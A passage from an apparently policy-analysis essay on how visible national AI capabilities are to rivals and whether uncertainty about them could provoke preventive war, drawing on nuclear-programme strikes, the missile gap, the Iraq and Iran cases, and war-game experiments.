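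China can probably learn more about American data centres than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. American local governments often put building documents online, including site diagrams and the number of backup generators, and American companies boast about their projects to investors. Most of the sites in Epoch's database are in the United States, so Chinese analysts can start with free, detailed information about them. Epoch finds that permits are less widely available in some other countries. Chinese builders also tend to put a roof over their substations, which makes the sites a little harder to recognise.

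Americans have other sources. *China AI Infrastructure Surge*, published in May 2025 by the private intelligence company Strider and the technology think tank SCSP, maps Chinese AI sites using Strider's proprietary data. Chinese officials also disclose a lot. For example, a local government notice helped Epoch estimate when one of the Horinger buildings would open. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI compute in May, or 277 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. This was about 17% of the national total, which implies about 1,600 exaflops nationwide. That total doesn't show how much of the compute is in use or who is using it.

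The same degree of visibility can have opposite effects on the two governments. American officials can see that China has far fewer advanced chips and that its flagship Huawei site has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, by the November figure in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It is somewhat reassuring that China can't suddenly put more computing power than the United States into a giant training run, although Kimi K2.5 is a reason not to rely on this too much. Chinese officials can see several American sites that could each train a model much larger than anything in China. They can't tell which sites are doing so, and what they can see gives them little reason to assume the best.

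### Whether a rival would see a breakthrough coming

The table gives a rough judgement of how long each part of a country's AI might stay hidden from a capable rival.

| Part of a country's AI | What a rival can usually see | How long the rest may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Large data centres** | Location, power and growth | Not long, since construction takes a year or more |
| **Small or disguised sites** | Very little | Possibly for years |
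| **Training runs** | Almost nothing from outside | Weeks or months, until release or a leak |
| **New algorithms** | What companies publish | Until someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers them |
| **Released open models** | Nearly everything | A few weeks of testing |
| **Released closed models** | What they can do, within wide errors | Their size and training compute, perhaps for good |
| **Unreleased models** | Announcements and leaks | One to four months in the cases above, but possibly much longer |
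| **Military systems** | Purchases and stated plans | Until an exercise or a war |

The premise that AI is opaque is only partly true. A state can follow its rival's general progress quite well, with a delay of some months, and can see the largest data centres a year or two before they open. A country with few advanced chips would have trouble secretly building a system far beyond the frontier unless it had found a much more efficient method.

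A rival can see much less during the months between the start of training and a model's release, and a dangerous threshold would probably be crossed in that period. For example, the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear could begin on machines that were already running, so satellites would show no change. The rival would have to rely on a leak, a spy inside the company or an announcement.

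A rival would also have to know what to look for. According to Pruet and colleagues, nobody yet knows how much computing and research it would take to reach important thresholds. They wrote from inside OpenAI, so company secrecy is only part of the problem. A rival could probably tell that another country had the means to attempt a breakthrough, but probably not whether it was two months or two years away.

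This conclusion depends on public sources, and intelligence agencies may know much more. They can intercept messages, recruit employees and break into company networks. If the CIA had a source in every leading Chinese laboratory, the table would greatly understate what the US government can see. Chinese agencies may already have a source in every leading American laboratory.

New evidence could settle some of the uncertainty. The American government could declassify what its agencies wrote about DeepSeek in the last months of 2024, which would show whether the agencies missed R1 or officials ignored their reports. Companies could let trusted outsiders record how capable their best internal model was on a given date, and publish the record a year later. In the meantime, analysts could forecast those capabilities from public information, then check their forecasts against the published records.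 Much of the fear of hidden AI would be exaggerated if the forecasts were usually within two or three months, but justified if they repeatedly missed large jumps.

A direct test of monitoring would be harder but more informative. A company could start and stop a large training run at a data centre on secret dates, while analysts tried to identify those dates from satellite images, electricity use and any other evidence they could gather from outside. If they did no better than chance, governments would know not to rely on this kind of monitoring for a warning.

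## What history and war games show about uncertainty and attack

Governments have often had to judge dangerous rivals on poor evidence, but the fear of being attacked seems to have rarely led them to attack first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter identified only three pre-emptive wars.

Reiter took the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in a standard academic list and asked whether each began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. Only three did, about 4.5%: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter thought states hold back partly because whoever strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' support. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders expected Egypt and Syria to attack that day, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused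 to let the air force strike first, largely because she feared losing American help.

Hidden capabilities were not always the problem in Reiter's three cases. In 1967 American intelligence expected Israel to win whichever side struck first, and the doubt was mostly about what Egypt intended. In 1950 secrecy did harm in a different way. China moved a large army into Korea without the Americans realising how big it was, so American troops kept advancing towards the Chinese border when they might otherwise have stopped.

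Reiter's figure is the share of wars that were pre-emptive. The share of frightening crises that end in a pre-emptive attack matters more for the Hobbesian trap, but there is no agreed count of such crises. Three wars would be an alarming record if there had been only ten crises in which both sides feared a surprise attack and could gain by moving first, but a reassuring one if there had been 300.

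Rare wars can also cause much of the total harm from war. The First World War killed about nine million soldiers, more than any other war on Reiter's list except the Second World War. One pre-emptive war between nuclear powers could be worse than all the others put together.

Reiter also left out wars that were mainly preventive, the kind that worry most writers on AI. An essay from the Carnegie Council says such wars are common, based on the reasons attackers give. But attackers have a motive to describe their wars as responses to a growing danger, so fear was probably the true cause less often than they claim.

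### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest parallel to an attack on an AI project is an attack on a nuclear programme. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Their companion article, *Attacking the Atom*, examines 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007.

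Most of these attacks took place during wars that had already begun. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two in peacetime, both by Israel: one on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and one on a Syrian reactor in 2007. States considered attacks more often than they made them. These examples come from Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*:

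| State considering an attack | Target | When | Why it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | China | Early 1960s | Officials thought the military costs were too high |
| **Soviet Union** | South Africa | 1970s | It asked for American help and did not get it |
| **India** | Pakistan | 1980s | Officials feared international condemnation, among other things |
| **United States** | North Korea | 1994 | The costs were high, and the two countries reached a deal |
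| **United States** | Syria | 2007 | President George W. Bush feared a backlash (Israel attacked instead) |

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government there, and divergent foreign policy interests each made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same result for violent conflict. They estimated its effect at 2.84 with a standard error of 1.01, which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The direction of the effect is therefore much clearer than its size, and the entry records no check of whether the result holds under other reasonable methods.

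These predictors mostly concern what a state might do with a bomb rather than how close it is to having one. The United States did not consider bombing British reactors in the early 1950s because it did not expect Britain to use a bomb against it. But autocracy may matter partly because autocracies are opaque. Fuhrmann notes that Bush called Iran's government "non-transparent" when he explained why it should not have nuclear weapons. Fear of how a state would use its capabilities and opacity about them would both make Americans more afraid of China's AI than of Britain's. The first predictor also applies to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea.

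Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attacks, and that concern about international condemnation had no apparent effect. This is hard to reconcile with the table, in which leaders held back for those reasons. One possible explanation is that the dataset groups attacks with serious plans to attack. A government risks little by drawing up a plan, so the fear of retaliation may matter only when it decides whether to carry the plan out. If so, the finding is weak evidence that a nuclear power would attack another's data centres despite the danger, though it suggests that such plans will exist.

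Secrecy protected some targets. Osiraq and the Syrian reactor were each the main bottleneck of a programme, and Israel knew where they were. But in the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed several Iraqi nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. A government that suspects a rival has hidden sites has more reason to be afraid but less reason to expect an attack to work. The same would be true of AI if a rival could keep copies of its best models in hidden places.

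### Attacking without proof

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power result from a state's decision to arm rather than from economic growth. If a rival could see that decision perfectly, the threat of attack would deter the state from arming, and there would be peace. If the state can arm in secret, it may try to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of arming.

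Invented numbers can illustrate a simplified version of this reasoning. A state loses 5 by arming in secret and gains 40 if it succeeds. If its rival attacks, the state loses 60, whether or not it has armed. The rival loses 100 if the state arms successfully. It loses only 25 by attacking, which always stops the programme, so it will attack if it finds proof of the programme.

When there is no proof, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the state never armed, its rival would have no reason to attack, and the state could then gain by arming. If it always armed, its rival would always attack, and the state would do better to save its money. In equilibrium, both therefore have to be unpredictable, unless the chance of finding proof is high enough to deter the state:

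| Chance of finding proof if the state arms | Chance of attack when there is no proof |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 88% |
| **20%** | 75% |
| **30%** | 50% |
| **More than 35%** | 0% |

The rival is willing to attack once it sees a 25% chance of a secret programme, so three quarters of the attacks it makes without proof would hit a state that had not armed. If the rival lost only 10 by attacking, it would be willing to attack at a 10% chance, and nine tenths of those attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that states are more likely to attack a country that is not arming when preventive war works well. Ways of attacking AI that do the attacker little harm, such as cyber sabotage, could therefore make mistaken attacks more likely.

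Better intelligence helps more reliably here than in the earlier example of false alarms, because the rival chooses whether to arm, and a moderate risk of being caught is enough to deter it. In the earlier example, the government could discover the rival's progress but not influence it, and discovering it could lead to an attack.

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear claim. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The United States had attacked a country that was not arming, as the theory predicts will sometimes happen. As Coe and Vaynman argued,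 Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspections partly because he feared what the Americans would do with the information.

The case fits less well in other respects. American leaders publicly expressed confidence in the evidence. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so false confidence may have mattered more than doubt. The evidence also improved before the war. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the United Nations Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

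Some scholars conclude that Iraq's suspected weapons were mainly a pretext, and that the Bush administration wanted to overthrow Saddam or demonstrate American power. The American treatment of North Korea gives this view some support. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States did not attack it. North Korea could have retaliated by shelling Seoul. Iraq is therefore good evidence that uncertainty makes it easier to attack a weak state that a government already regards as an enemy, but much weaker evidence that uncertainty would cause an attack on a strong one.

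### The strikes on Iran

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear sites was less likely than press reports implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a war against each other and Iran had spread its facilities across many places. On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked several of these facilities. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow.

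This is consistent with the statistical result, because in 2024 Israel and Iran openly attacked each other's territory for the first time, which gave them the violent history that usually comes before such strikes. Israel's attacks that year also damaged Iranian air defences, which made another attack less risky.

Iran's capabilities were unusually well known. In May 2025 the IAEA had reported that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. By the agency's measure, that was enough for about nine bombs if Iran enriched it further. The dispute was about Iran's intentions. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told Congress that American agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said when the attacks began that Iran could have one within a year, and perhaps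 within months.

Accurate measurements thus did not prevent an attack, and may have made it more likely by showing how large the stockpile had grown. After the attack, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer check where the uranium was. If a state bombed a rival's AI project, the rival might likewise end the openness that had let the attacker judge how advanced the project was, and the surviving researchers might start again somewhere less visible.

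### The missile gap

The American fear of a "missile gap" is the best-known case of a government that greatly overestimated a rival and did not attack. In August 1958, after the launch of Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. In June 1961, they thought it had 50 to 100 launchers ready. Corona, the first successful American spy satellite programme, then photographed most of the places where more launchers might be, and in September the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25. The 1958 forecast had been at least 20 times too high, and even the new estimate was more than double the four missiles the Soviet Union actually had.

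The fear caused a rapid American missile build-up, but several things made an attack unattractive. The United States had a large force of nuclear bombers, so it could wait even if it fell behind in missiles. President Eisenhower also doubted the most alarming forecasts, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights. He could not easily use the photographs to reassure the public without revealing the flights.

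By September 1961 American officials had much less reason to fear a Soviet attack, but they could also see that an American one might succeed. That month, during the Berlin crisis, the White House official Carl Kaysen wrote a study of how a small surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet nuclear force on the ground. The idea was plausible only because that force was so small. President Kennedy did not act on it. In October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. Some historians think this helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

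The satellites thus made the United States less afraid but gave the Soviet Union more reason for fear. The same could happen with AI. If American officials discovered that China was much further behind than they had thought, they would have less reason to attack out of fear. But if China learned of the discovery, it might worry that the United States no longer had much reason to hold back.

### The decision not to attack China

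Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb so seriously that, according to Fuhrmann, his government considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using small nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

Lyndon Johnson became president that November. In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack would probably only delay the bomb. On 15 September the president's senior advisers met and decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open the option of bombing the facilities if war broke out for another reason.

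American satellites had photographed a Chinese test site that was nearly ready for use. But analysts thought China did not yet have enough material for a bomb, because they expected it to use plutonium. In August 1964 they judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October.

Better information about the date would probably not have changed the decision, because the advisers already accepted that a test was coming. The decision depended on the judgement that a country with thousands of nuclear bombs could tolerate China having a few. That judgement proved right, at least in that China did not become the reckless nuclear power Kennedy had feared. A government could not reason this way if it expected a rival's AI to disarm it within months, but it could if it shared Fearon's view that its nuclear weapons would survive.

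### War games and experiments

History can't show what would have happened if leaders had known more or less. Researchers can vary what people know in an experiment, but the participants are not deciding whether to start a real war.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer came closest to testing the claim about hidden capabilities in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). In their war game, 580 players worked in groups as the leaders of a country in a crisis with another nuclear power. Some groups had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system might be vulnerable, some were in both positions and some in neither. If technological uncertainty caused pre-emption, the groups with a possible weakness should have been the quickest to use nuclear weapons.

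The results gave that idea little support. The groups that had a way into the enemy's system posed the more obvious danger, because they were often eager to use it. Confidence in an advantage tempted players more than doubts about their own safety frightened them. But the game leaves out a great deal, since players spent hours rather than years with their rival and nobody would die if they were wrong. It also concerned a weakness in existing weapons, not an approaching breakthrough that might make all of them useless.

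Games about an AI race are less rigorous. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and companies developing advanced AI. Races often made the imagined world less stable, international agreements emerged but were fragile, and weak cybersecurity repeatedly affected who was ahead. The situations in Abecassis's exercises were similarly unstable.

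But the findings come from the impressions of the people who ran the sessions, and there was no comparison group. The designers also set how quickly AI advances in the game and how dangerous it is. If the rules allow one team to win outright, players will race to do so. Such games can reveal mistakes that leaders might make, but not how probable those mistakes are. A better test would give some teams accurate reports about the other side's AI and others vague ones, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each group attacks.

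Laboratory experiments are better controlled but simpler. In *Preemptive Strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi gave pairs of people in Japan some money, and gave one or both of them a button. Pressing it first cost the presser a little, cost the other person much more, and stopped that person from pressing. If nobody pressed, both kept all their money. People with a button attacked more often when the other person had one too. Since attacking earned them nothing, this is good evidence that fear alone can make people strike first. But the participants were strangers who could not talk, threaten retaliation or ask for help, all of which Reiter's states relied on.

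Dustin Tingley tested a preventive motive in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Participants repeatedly divided money while their bargaining strength changed. Bargaining failed more often when further rounds were more likely, because the side losing strength had more to lose later. This did not require secrets. The experiment therefore supports Powell's argument about commitment, and suggests that a long future together doesn't always make rivals cooperate.

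In another experiment, reported in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American people whether to attack the nuclear sites of an unnamed country that was developing a bomb. Support was more than ten percentage points lower in both samples if the target was a democracy. This agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about autocracies, even though respondents knew equally little else about each country. The experiment measured the views of voters, however, and the officials who would plan a strike on a data centre may think differently.

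### How far the nuclear cases carry over to AI

A nuclear programme has signs that experts on all sides recognise. It needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh, and a bomb test leaves traces that are hard to hide. In September 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had already tested one. An American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion within days, so the government soon learned that the forecast was wrong.

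A government could not measure a rival's progress toward superintelligence, and it would have no sign comparable to radioactive dust that the rival had succeeded. It might attack a harmless project, as the United States did in Iraq, or it might never find a moment that seemed to justify an attack.

In Debs and Monteiro's argument, the threat of attack also deters a state from arming because arming is a decision. If a company's AI became dangerous gradually, its government might never make that decision, and a threat can't deter a government from arming if it doesn't notice that it is doing so.

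Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would reduce the problem. The nuclear record offers only limited reassurance. Israel bombed Osiraq even though France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and the IAEA inspected it. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, although West German companies had been building it to produce electricity. A frightened government may care more about what a facility could become than what it is for, so it might attack commercial data centres even if everyone agreed that they were commercial.

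Other differences make an attack over AI less likely. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. Fuhrmann found that governments had sometimes considered attacking a nuclear power's facilities, as the Soviet Union did during its 1969 border crisis with China, but had almost never attacked. In the exception he gives, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War and missed. This record supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of war over AGI, but it would matter less if leaders believed AI was about to defeat their nuclear deterrent.

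A model by Bas and Coe (2011) suggests when that might happen. It applies to any new military technology, from the muskets that Māori tribes acquired in nineteenth-century New Zealand to nuclear weapons. If one side already has the technology, war is more likely when a shift in power is probable and would be large and lasting. If neither side has it, war is more likely when one side has a better chance of getting it, and when both expect war once either side gets it.

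That last condition matters for AI because a country that feared a rival's monopoly on superintelligence might fight even if it was unsure how close superintelligence was. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. But it had only a few hundred bombs when the monopoly ended, and could not have been sure of defeating the Soviet Union with them. A country that thought superintelligence would make victory quick and safe would not be restrained by the same doubt, and its rival would know that.
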